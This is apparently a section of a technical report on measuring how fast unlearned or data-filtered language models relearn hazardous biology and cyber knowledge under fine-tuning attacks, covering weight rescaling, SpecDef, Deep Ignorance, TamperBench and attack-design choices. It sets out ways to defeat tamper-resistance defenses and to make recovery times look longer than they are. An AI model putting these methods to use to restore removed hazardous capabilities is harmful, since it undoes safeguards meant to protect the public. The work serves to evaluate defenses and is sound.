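TAR and RepNoise changed their models' answers as well as their relearning speed, so lost knowledge may explain some of the slowness. Changing the weights while keeping the model's outputs the same avoids this ambiguity. This is possible because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and a function-preserving rescaling replaces one such set with another. The rescaling can't remove any knowledge, because the model still gives the same output to every input. But it can change relearning speed, because gradient descent works on the weights and can be fast from one set and make almost no progress from another.

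### Two weights

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues extend their one-weight example to two weights, with the model $f(x)=abx$. The input is again $+1$ or $-1$ and the target output is $x$, so the attack needs $ab=1$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=(ab-1)\,b,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=(ab-1)\,a.$$

Suppose one developer releases the model with $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and another with $(0,0)$. Both models output zero for every input, so both are perfect solutions for a developer who wanted that. From $(0,1)$ the gradient for $a$ is $-1$ and the gradient for $b$ is zero. With a learning rate of 1, recovery takes one step, which leads to $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero. From $(0,0)$ both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves and the recovery time is infinite.

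The infinite recovery time depends on starting at exactly $(0,0)$. If an attacker first sets both weights to 0.01, the outputs change by only 0.0001, and seven steps at the same learning rate bring the model within 4% of the target. A tester who ran plain gradient descent from the released weights would correctly report that the model never recovered, but this result wouldn't show that the model resists other attacks.

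### A scale that one learning rate repairs

A slightly different model allows finer control. Let the output be $z=a\cdot s\cdot x$, where $s$ is a fixed number and the attack trains only $a$. The developer releases the model with $a=0$, so it outputs zero whatever $s$ is. The target is again $x$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The residual $r=1-as$ is the share of the target that the model still misses. One gradient step changes $a$ by $\eta s(1-as)$, and therefore

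$$r_{t+1}=(1-\eta s^2)\,r_t,\qquad r_t=(1-0.1\,s^2)^t.$$

The table gives the number of steps until the residual falls to 0.1.

| Scale $s$ | Residual after each step, relative to the step before | Steps to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 2,302 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | never (diverges) |

All four models produce identical outputs. Increasing $s$ speeds up recovery until each step overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct, and then the attack fails completely. So a model can resist an attack because its loss is too flat or too steep.

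The number of relearning steps here depends only on $\eta s^2$. An attacker who sets the learning rate to $0.1/s^2$ relearns in 22 steps again, with a rate of 10 for $s=0.1$ and 0.004 for $s=5$. A sweep over a wide enough range of learning rates would therefore expose this obstacle.

The earlier classifier experiment with the 500-step budget used the same construction. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues put the classifier, which sorts news articles into four topics, on top of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. They multiplied one matrix in the classifier by fourteen values of $s$ and set the trainable matrix to zero, so all fourteen versions had outputs identical to the last bit. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, the median number of steps to reach 70% accuracy was 1 at $s=1$, 51 at $s=0.05$, 136 at $s=0.03$ and 306 at $s=0.02$. No run with a smaller $s$ reached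 70% within 500 steps.

The formula predicts that the number of steps grows with $1/s^2$ when $s$ is small, so reducing $s$ from 0.03 to 0.02 should raise it from 136 to 306 (a factor of 2.25). The measured number was also 306, though the exact match is partly luck because the team checked accuracy only every five steps. To restore the original speed at $s=0.02$, an attacker would need a learning rate of 250, which hardly anyone would think to include in a sweep.

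### A rescaling that no single learning rate repairs

The repair works because the attack trains only one weight. If the attack trains both weights of $f(x)=abx$, a developer can multiply $a$ by $\alpha$ and divide $b$ by $\alpha$. This keeps $ab$, and therefore the outputs, the same, but it changes the gradient for each weight.

The general derivation is short. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\theta'=A\theta$ the rescaled ones, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $\mathcal{L}(A\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for all $\theta$. The chain rule gives $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)=A^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$, and so $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')=A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. A gradient step on the rescaled model is

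$$\theta'_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\eta A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ translates the step back into the original weights:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),\qquad P=A^{-1}A^{-\top}.$$

The matrix $P$ is a preconditioner, which means that it stretches or shrinks the gradient before the step. For $A=\mathrm{diag}(\alpha,\alpha^{-1})$ it is

$$P=\mathrm{diag}(\alpha^{-2},\alpha^{2}).$$

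The effective learning rates change by a factor of $\alpha^2$ for two reasons. When $a$ becomes $\alpha$ times larger, its gradient becomes $\alpha$ times smaller, and each step also counts for $\alpha$ times less in the original units. Both effects are reversed for $b$. With $\alpha=10$, the attack behaves as if it trained $a$ with a hundredth of the chosen learning rate and $b$ with a hundred times that rate. Changing the learning rate multiplies both by the same number, so the effective rate for $b$ stays 10,000 times the rate for $a$.

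Applied to the release $(0,1)$, this rescaling gives $(0,\,0.1)$. There the model looks like the scaled one with $s=0.1$, for which a learning rate of 10 restored the 22-step recovery. Here the same rate makes the run diverge, because a rate that suits $a$ is far too high for $b$. The first step moves $a$ to 1, which brings the output to a tenth of the target. The second moves $a$ to 1.9 but $b$ from 0.1 to 9.1, so the output jumps to about 17 times the target. An attacker would need a separate learning rate for each weight, or could simply undo the rescaling.

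Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same kind of freedom in their attention layers. These layers compute a query vector and a key vector for each piece of text and take dot products between queries and keys. If a developer multiplies all query weights by $\alpha$ and divides all key weights by $\alpha$, every dot product stays the same. The change takes one pass over the weights and needs no data.

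Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried this on Pythia-14M, an even smaller language model. They made six versions, with $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 8, and trained each with plain SGD to memorize the same 128 random pairs of items and words in the same order. The versions started with no measurable difference in their outputs, but they needed between 865 and 1,825 steps to reach the same loss. The experiment used a single seed. Because the pairs were random, no version could have learned them beforehand, so the rescaling had changed how fast the model learned something new.

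This limits what anyone can guarantee about recovery time. A guarantee that depends only on properties the rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the model's outputs, must hold for every rescaled version of the model, including the one that relearns fastest.

### SpecDef

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues introduced SpecDef in February 2026. It uses the same freedom to make a full-size language model as hard to train as possible. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues start from the fact that every weight matrix $W$ factors as

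$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ stretches them, and its entries are called singular values. SpecDef picks a few layers (five random ones in the main experiments) and multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each by a large number $\alpha$. This turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$ and $W$ into $W'=U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}$. Directly after each changed layer, it inserts a compensating layer, $C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}$, which shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two layers together do what the old one did:

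$$CW'=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}\,U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}=W.$$

The inserted layer is needed because a transformer applies nonlinear functions between its existing layers, so a correction made in a later layer would usually not cancel the change.

The two-weight model shows why this makes the loss steeper. Let $b$ stand for the inflated matrix and $a$ for the compensating layer. The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ has curvature $b^2$ in the direction of $a$, so when the developer replaces $(a,b)$ with $(a/\alpha,\,\alpha b)$, that curvature grows by a factor of $\alpha^2$. In a real network, the growth depends on how well the inflated directions line up with the signals in neighboring layers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss. The bound rises in proportion to the inflated singular value, but it also depends on this alignment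 and gives no information when the alignment is zero. Inflating 25 directions instead of one makes it more likely that some of them line up with those signals.

Gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature, so an attacker has to take smaller steps as $L$ grows. But according to Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth, because the updates become too small to have an effect. SpecDef raises the curvature until every stable learning rate is too low to teach the model anything. They suggest starting with $\alpha$ at about a million, the reciprocal of the lowest useful rate, though they found that much smaller values were often enough.

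The main test used SpecDef with $\alpha=10{,}000$ on a version of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with ELM. The untreated column gives the average number of steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP-bio. The next column gives the SpecDef model's accuracy when its run collapsed, which always happened by the tenth step.

| Learning rate | Steps to recover without SpecDef | Accuracy at collapse with SpecDef |
|---|---|---|
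| 0.000001 | 120 | 19.5% |
| 0.000005 | 33 | 17.1% |
| 0.000008 | 30 | 17.6% |
| 0.00001 | 23 | 19.1% |
| 0.00003 | 20 | 19.5% |

Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, the treatment hardly changed the model's benchmark scores, but all three seeds collapsed at every rate. Optimizers designed to cope with curvature also failed at high enough settings. However, an attacker who understands the construction can get around it.

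The same kind of rewriting could speed up an attack when $\alpha$ is smaller, as in the scaled model, where $s=3$ gave a recovery in one step and $s=5$ gave none. In a test on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion weights, a LoRA attack at the lowest learning rate needed 580 steps to reach the 60% threshold. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, the runs reached the threshold or collapsed after an average of 16 steps and ended with an average score of 67%. At least one of these runs damaged the model, so the lower step count doesn't only reflect faster recovery. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that a moderate $\alpha$ can accelerate optimizers like Adam, and they use this against earlier defenses. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, every run on GPT-OSS-20B collapsed.

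SpecDef proves that recovery time can change while the model's knowledge stays the same, but it doesn't show how often obstruction causes slow relearning in other models. A tester who looks at the weights would easily spot SpecDef, because it adds layers and makes some singular values thousands of times larger. Rescaling the query and key matrices leaves only a difference in size between them, and a defense trained against simulated attacks may produce steep directions without such obvious signs.

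The effect also weakens comparisons between models. If one model relearns in 50 steps and another in 150, the difference may reflect how much of the unlearned knowledge each one kept, or how its weights are scaled. Ordinary training doesn't produce a standard scale, so models from different training runs could differ in scale unintentionally.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous texts out of the training data seems to leave no doubt about removal, because the model can't have hidden knowledge from texts it wasn't trained on. In practice, such a model is the closest thing to a reference model.

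*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reports the largest open experiment of this kind. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model saw the unfiltered data. For another, the strongest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 typical of hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labeled test set, but on a more varied test set, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filter therefore also removed a good deal of harmless biology, which may have made the model slower to learn the hazardous part.

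Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio, far better than guessing, and three other language models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the questions from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the other 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7%, and one with a milder filter in the final stage 33.9%. The model with the milder filter lost only about one point on the general MMLU benchmark. The researchers also tested the models without showing the answer options, and the filtered models then scored about as well as chance.

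The fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens of scientific papers on hazardous biology and ran for up to 10,000 steps. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models' scores rose somewhat but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The team compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. They estimate that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as such post-training methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

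O'Brien and colleagues wrote that their attacks could give only a lower bound on the worst case and that other attacks would probably do better. In the University of Oxford's announcement, however, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the filtered models did learn something.

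The strong-filter model did much worse in Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' February 2026 comparison of defenses. At a learning rate of 0.00001 it was still at 48% after 510 steps, but at three times that rate it passed 60% after about 126 steps. The threshold, questions and training setup differed from the original test, so this doesn't contradict the 10,000-step result. But it does show that the number of steps depends on the attack.

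### The rescaling test

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues applied the query and key rescaling to the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one. They trained each model on 1,173 of the WMDP-bio questions with their answers and kept the remaining 100 for testing. The attack trained all the weights with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.00025 for one pass over the questions (293 steps). The three seeds differed only in the order of the questions. The table gives the average final accuracy and the median number of steps until training accuracy first reached 60%, checked every 25 steps.

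| Model | Scale $\alpha$ | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With the original weights, the filtered model relearned more slowly and reached a lower score, as expected if filtering makes relearning harder. After rescaling, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. At $\alpha=8$ the attack behaves as if it trained the query weights with 1/64 of the learning rate and the key weights with 64 times that rate, which evidently suited the filtered model better. Rescaling the unfiltered model by 1/24 slowed its relearning from 125 to 225 steps, and it also did worse on the held-out questions than the filtered model with its original weights.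 A tester who compared only these two versions would conclude that the model trained on the hazardous texts was more resistant.

The slowed model is the most convincing part of the test. Its developers had not filtered its data, and the rescaling preserved its outputs, but it took longer to recover than a model whose data they had filtered. It took 225, 225 and 250 steps across three seeds, against 150, 175 and 150 for the filtered model, so the random order of the questions is unlikely to explain the difference. On this evidence, it is easy to fake a recovery time as long as the one filtering produced.

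Rosati, Carbo and colleagues go further in places, calling the tamper resistance reported for filtering an artifact of how the weights were scaled and suggesting that filtering may have little or no effect once scaling is taken into account. Elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, and that narrower claim is much better supported.

The held-out questions are one reason for caution, because rescaling reduced the filtered model's deficit on them from about 15 points to 6 but didn't remove it. With 100 questions and three seeds, the remaining gap could be chance or a real effect of filtering. Matching the unfiltered model on questions that the attack trained on is a weaker result, since the model may have memorized the answers.

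The comparison is also uneven because it sets a rescaled version of the filtered model against the unfiltered model as released. To test whether filtering makes a difference when attackers can rescale, one would need to compare the two models at the scale where each relearns fastest. The unfiltered model might also relearn faster at another scale, which would restore the gap. The test covers only two scales per model, so it doesn't rule this out.

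The attack also lasted only 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original, and it used exam questions instead of scientific papers. Training on the questions can teach a model the benchmark's quirks, such as a link between an answer's length and whether it is correct, along with any biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related worry by training their models on about 99,000 other multiple-choice documents, which raised scores by only two points. But those documents came from a different benchmark, so they would teach the general format better than the quirks of WMDP-bio. The rescaling test also used the full set of questions, including the 405 that models could answer from the options alone. It shows that the filtered model can learn to score well on the exam, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly the model can learn the subject.

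The rescaling has its full effect under plain SGD, but most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant. An idealized Adam would move every weight by a fixed distance per step, whatever the size of its gradient, so only the change in the weights' scale would matter. The effective learning rates would then change by factors of $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$ instead of $1/\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, which at $\alpha=8$ means a factor of 8 instead of 64. Under such an optimizer the rescaling should still matter, but probably less. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used a single learning rate, so it is also unclear how much of the original gap an ordinary learning-rate sweep would have closed.

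All this rests on one preprint by a team that had already argued against relying on such defenses. The objections affect how much of the original result is left, but not the claim that recovery time depends on the scaling of the weights. That claim follows from the derivation and holds in every experiment the team ran.

O'Brien's team does not appear to have answered the rescaling test directly. In an autumn post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) wrote that he was somewhat worried that the work had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering", because attackers can fine-tune a filtered model on the relevant data or put the information in the prompt. He now thinks the paper should have stressed that filtering isn't enough for models with public weights. The post doesn't mention rescaling, so it isn't a concession on that point.

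One argument from the original work still holds after the rescaling test. O'Brien and colleagues noted that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expected good training data to be the harder thing to get, since the data and questions behind WMDP had cost more than $200,000 to make. Rescaling a model makes each step more effective but doesn't supply any texts. If filtering forces an attacker to collect expert material, it makes relearning harder in a way that a step count measures badly.

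O'Brien and colleagues' results also suggest that relearning would work differently for a habit like reward hacking. They examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They speculate that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without those documents. If reward hacking is a tendency of this kind, even a reference model might pick it up quickly, and a model that relearned it much more slowly than the reference would show signs of obstruction.

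## Choosing the attacks: seeds, learning rates, data and budgets

A relearning test can make a model look resistant because the attack used an unlucky seed, a poor learning rate or unsuitable data, or stopped too early. These causes don't depend on what the model still knows, so a tester has to rule them out before drawing conclusions from slow recovery. That takes a set of attacks, which the tester can build one choice at a time.

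### Seeds

A random seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples or the starting values of the weights that LoRA adds. Runs that differ only in their seeds can have very different results, as Qi and colleagues found with TAR.

Suppose an attack brings the behavior back in 40% of its runs. A tester who runs it once has a 60% chance of seeing it fail and passing a model that an attacker could break within a few tries. If the tester runs it five times with different seeds, the chance that all five runs fail is $0.6^5$, or 7.8%. In general, an attack with success rate $p$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The table gives this probability for a few cases. The last column gives the number of runs needed to bring it below 5%.

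| Success rate of the attack | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

Five runs are a reasonable minimum for attacks that often work, but they will usually miss an attack that works one time in twenty. An attack with a 45% success rate still fails five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five failures are good evidence only against success rates above 45%. For three failures, the limit is 63%.

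Selection makes this worse. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a model, all equally weak against the 40% attack, gives each one the five-run test and releases one that passes. The chance that at least one version passes is $1-(1-0.078)^{10}$, or about 55%, although none is better than the others. The tester can correct for this with five more runs on the chosen version, using seeds that played no part in choosing it. A version that passed by luck will fail this second test 92% of the time.

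### Learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran the widest published sweep of learning rates against defended models, testing the same attack at five rates with three seeds each and a budget of 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps until a model passed 60% on WMDP-bio. GradDiff is an unlearning method that raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on harmless text.

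| Learning rate | Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | TAR | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | not within 510 | not within 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 | 223 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 | 90 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 | 70 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 | 50 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR models ended at 31%, barely above their starting 29%. At ten times that rate, they recovered in 66 steps. Seven methods in the sweep survived the lowest rate, but none of them lasted longer than 66 steps on average at the highest. The undefended model also learned slowly at the lowest rate, so that rate was a poor test of the defenses. A tester should run every rate on an undefended model first and put little weight on a failed attack at a rate where even that model hardly learns.

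At the four higher learning rates, the attack needed three to seven times as many steps against TAR as against the undefended model. The learning rate also affects which defense looks better, because the attack took longer against GradDiff than against TAR at the second-lowest rate but less time at the highest.

The sweep must include the attacker's best learning rate. If recovery is fastest at the edge of the range, the best rate may lie outside it, and the tester should extend the range until recovery slows again or the runs diverge. TAR's recovery time had leveled off by the top of this range, but the undefended model's was still falling, so the sweep may not have found the undefended model's shortest time. The counts appear to come in tens, so "10" may mean only that the model had recovered by the first check.

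The attacks also need to vary the learning-rate schedule. TAR's earlier attackers succeeded by starting with a low learning rate and raising it later, which a sweep over constant rates would miss.

### Different starting points

Even at a well-chosen learning rate, two step counts may not be comparable, because the models can start at different distances from the threshold. The undefended model started at 48% and needed 12 more points to reach it, while the TAR model started at 29% and needed 31. Some of TAR's extra steps may reflect only that larger gap. But the effect of a lower start is hard to predict, since the ELM model started even lower than TAR and at some learning rates took hardly longer than the undefended model.

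Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that starting accuracy could distort the comparison, but point out that every earlier method eventually reached the threshold, wherever it started. That supports their main claim, that all these defenses fail, but it doesn't show whether a defense that lasts 66 steps is better than one that lasts 50. To compare defenses, the tester should publish the whole accuracy curve and the recovery times for several thresholds. The tester can also count the steps a defended model takes to go from 48% to 60%, because the undefended model had to cover the same range. If the defended model is much slower there too, its low starting point can't fully explain its longer recovery time.

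Comparing defenses across base models is a bigger problem. The sweep included the filtered model from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, which took 126 steps at the highest learning rate, while the undefended Llama model took 10. The whole difference can't be credited to filtering, because the two models also differ in size, training data and developer. Even the unfiltered model from the same experiment learned nothing useful at rates below 0.00001, so a rate that is normal for one model can be far too low for another. The filtered model should be compared with that unfiltered model, each at its own best rate.

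### Attack data

The training data determines what a successful attack proves and which defenses it can expose. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and made models forget some of those authors. They then fine-tuned the same models on questions about the other authors (harmless data), on the forgotten questions, or on a mixture. The scores below are for a version of Llama with 3 billion weights. They run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the forgotten material can still be extracted.

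| Model | Before attack | Harmless data | Forgotten data | Mixture | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 | 0.339 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| GradDiff | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.462 |

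NPO trains a model to disprefer the forgotten answers, and gradient ascent is training with the loss reversed. RMU looked nearly perfect before the attack and held up fairly well against harmless data and against forgotten data, but the mixture broke it completely. A tester who used only the forgotten data would have ranked RMU above NPO, but under the mixture RMU did worse, with a score almost three times NPO's.

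In the first row, the model that had never seen the forgotten authors hardly improved, even when the attack data contained the answers. The attacks were evidently too short to teach the material from scratch, so most of what the other models recovered must have come from information they had kept.

After unlearning by gradient ascent, training on harmless data recovered more than training on the forgotten data did. Gradient ascent had damaged the model in general, and the harmless training seems to have repaired the damage, since the measure of the model's remaining ability rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

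Chen and colleagues also explain why attacks that use harmless data can fail to reverse unlearning. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the input it multiplies. If that input is active on forgotten material but inactive on harmless text, an attack that uses only harmless text never changes the weight. Any change that unlearning made to the weight remains, and an attack that includes the forgotten material can still reverse it.

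A developer who knows that the test will use only harmless data can therefore pass it by changing only such weights. Chen and colleagues' own method works roughly this way, setting weights to zero if they matter for the forgotten material but not for the rest. On questions about cyberattacks, a model treated with it scored 42.9% before an attack with harmless data and 41.7% after it. They disclose this limitation, and on TOFU they also tested the method against the mixture, where it did better than the other methods but lost some general ability. The cyberattack result, however, comes from harmless data, the kind the method is best placed to resist.

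### Recovery or re-teaching

When the attack data contain the answers, a model may learn them during the attack. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by dividing the facts the model was supposed to forget into two sets, training the model on one and testing it only on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out the second set from the first. For example, learning one person's birthday doesn't help anyone guess another's.

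If accuracy on the untrained facts rises, the model must have kept them, as with the celebrity facts. Deeb and Roger found that this attack recovered 88% of models' pre-unlearning accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. They also warn that tests on facts added by later fine-tuning may overestimate how robust an unlearning method is. This warning applies to TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach models facts about invented authors.

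Questions from a single benchmark are rarely independent in this sense because they share quirks. A reference model is a good check here too. If it improves on the held-out questions after the same attack, its gain shows how much the attack taught about the benchmark itself, and only recovery beyond that gain is evidence of retained knowledge.

The design works poorly for reward hacking. Training a model to cheat on some coding tasks might make it cheat on others even if it had never cheated before, so distinguishing recovery from re-teaching requires a comparison with a reference model.

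The answer-free attacks test whether the model kept any of the material it was meant to forget, but an attacker who already has the full material will use it. A complete set of attacks should therefore include harmless data, part of the forgotten material (with tests on the rest), all of the forgotten material, and a mixture of forgotten and harmless data.

### Search budget

Testing every combination of five seeds, five learning rates and four kinds of data takes 100 runs, before any variation in schedule or length. Someone has to decide how many to try, and a developer who tunes a defense for months and then tests it with three default settings will usually conclude that it works.

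*TamperBench* runs the same automatic search for every pairing of 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Most of the attacks fine-tune the model, some on harmless data and some on harmful data, and one manipulates the model's internal activity directly. The search tries 40 settings for each pair, for 7,560 trials in all. It keeps the setting that makes the model comply most with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, provided that the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

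Each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had hardened and released, one of them with TAR. The most damaging attacks usually combined fine-tuning with the tricks people use in prompts to get around refusals. Comparing models before and after their developers' final training gave opposite results for Llama-3 and Qwen3, so a tester can't assume that a result for one model family holds for another.

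The limit on lost ability matters a lot. When the team allowed a 20% loss, harmfulness rose further. When they removed the limit, the search found models that answered everything but were too damaged to be much help, because nothing in the score penalized the damage. The limit is also somewhat noisy. The team measured ability on 560 questions, and for a model that gets 40% of them right, a 10% loss is four percentage points, about twice the standard error of the score.

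The benchmark measures how harmful a model becomes, not how many steps it takes to get there. To adapt it for relearning speed, a tester would search for the setting that reaches the threshold in the fewest steps, under the same limit on lost ability. Each run should have enough steps for a reference model to learn the behavior. Otherwise, a run without recovery could mean either that the model had lost the knowledge or that no model could have learned it in so few steps. Testers should also report how much data the attack used, because a step on eight examples teaches less than a step on 128.

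### Reporting the fastest recovery

After a search like this, the tester has hundreds of results and has to decide which number to publish. For any claim about attackers, that number should be the worst-case recovery time, since attackers can use whichever attack is fastest.

The mean is also easy to distort. Suppose one attack recovers the behavior in 20 steps and nine others fail within a budget of 510. If the tester counts each failure as 510, the mean is 461. Adding more bad attacks would make the same model look more resistant. The minimum also avoids the problem of how to count censored runs.

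The 223 steps listed for GradDiff in the table of learning rates is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 248. These figures match two runs of 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step budget. The average final accuracy of 57% also fits one run falling short of the 60% threshold. If so, no run took close to 223 steps, and the attack works in about 80 steps two times out of three. Someone who repeats an attack until it works, giving up on each run after $T$ steps, needs $T/p$ steps on average, where $p$ is the success rate. With $T = 80$ and $p = 2/3$, that is about 120 steps.

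The comparison on TOFU shows the same distortion when the attacks use different kinds of data. RMU ranked second of the four unlearning methods in the table by its average over the three attacks, but last by its result under the worst attack.

The minimum is unreliable on its own because it gets smaller the longer a tester searches, so two teams with different budgets could report different numbers for the same model. The fastest of a few hundred runs is also likely to be a lucky one. The tester can deal with both problems by publishing the number of runs along with the result and by repeating the fastest attack with new seeds. For example, a tester might report that the fastest attack in a search of 300 runs used the mixed data at a certain learning rate, and that it recovered the behavior within 70 steps in four out of five new runs.

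The second is that the minimum is too pessimistic if nobody is attacking. A company worried only about accidents wants to know how often ordinary fine-tuning would bring the behavior back. The mean recovery time over a list of attacks doesn't measure that either, unless the attacks happen to resemble what customers do. The share of realistic fine-tuning runs in which the behavior returned would be more useful. *TamperBench* reports an average over its malicious attacks next to the worst case, as a hint of how much searching an attacker might need, which is a reasonable use for an average.

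### Tests with a single setting

Many researchers still test relearning with one setting. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents an unlearning method and reports its main results over five seeds, but its relearning test uses one seed, one learning rate and one pass over the forgotten data. In the smallest version of the task, that data is 40 questions. After this attack, a score that combines forgetting with general ability had fallen by 69% on average for its method and by 61% for PDU, a competing method.

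The team's conclusion that their method is vulnerable to relearning is sound. A weak attack is enough to show this, because stronger attacks could only make the result worse. A weak attack that failed would have shown very little. The test can't establish that PDU resists relearning better, though, since an eight-point gap from a single seed may be chance. The score also falls when the attack damages general ability, so the 69% may not consist entirely of recovered knowledge.

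A claim of resistance needs more support. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, reports two versions of a method that limits unlearning to directions that harmless questions in the same field barely use. In the abstract, Ronchetti claims "durable resistance against adversarial relearning". This claim is based on a test that fine-tuned each model for 100 steps at one learning rate and recorded when it regained half of the accuracy it had lost on 1,987 questions about cyberattacks. Neither version regained that much within the 100 steps, while a model trained the same way without the restriction did so in 30.

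There was hardly any lost accuracy to regain. One of the two versions had lowered the model's score from 49.3% to 48.2%, or about 23 questions, so 12 more correct answers would have counted as half recovery. The whole drop is about as large as the standard error of the score. The unrestricted version had lost more accuracy and ended above the original model's score, so the attack could teach the model something. But with so little accuracy to regain, it is still impossible to tell resistance from noise, and Ronchetti lists the small margin among the limitations.

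On another model in the same study, Granite-4.2-3B, the method lowered accuracy from 38% to 28%, close to guessing. In a relearning test, that model would have had ten points of accuracy to recover, although it had also lost 20 points of general ability.

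## Testing with optimizers that were kept out of training

If every attack in a test uses the same optimizer, a model may pass only because its training made it resist that optimizer, even if the test covers many seeds, learning rates and datasets. TAR's simulated attacks all used AdamW, so its resistance to relearning may be specific to AdamW. A tester can check this by attacking with a held-out optimizer, meaning one that played no part in training or selecting the model.

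### How far a test departs from training

People call an attack "unseen" whether it changes one setting or the whole approach. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on biology with 28 attacks. The table sorts them by how they differ from the attacks simulated during training, which all trained every weight with AdamW for 64 steps.

| What the test attack changes | Examples | Number of TAR's biology attacks |
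|---|---|---|
| Settings or data | Learning rate, warm-up, batch size, number of steps, other texts | 20 |
| Optimizer | SGD, Adadelta, schedule-free AdamW | 6 |
| Trainable weights | LoRA instead of all weights | 2 |
| Training objective | Restoring the behavior while also training for usefulness | 0 |
| Knowledge of the defense | An attack designed around how the defense works | 0 |

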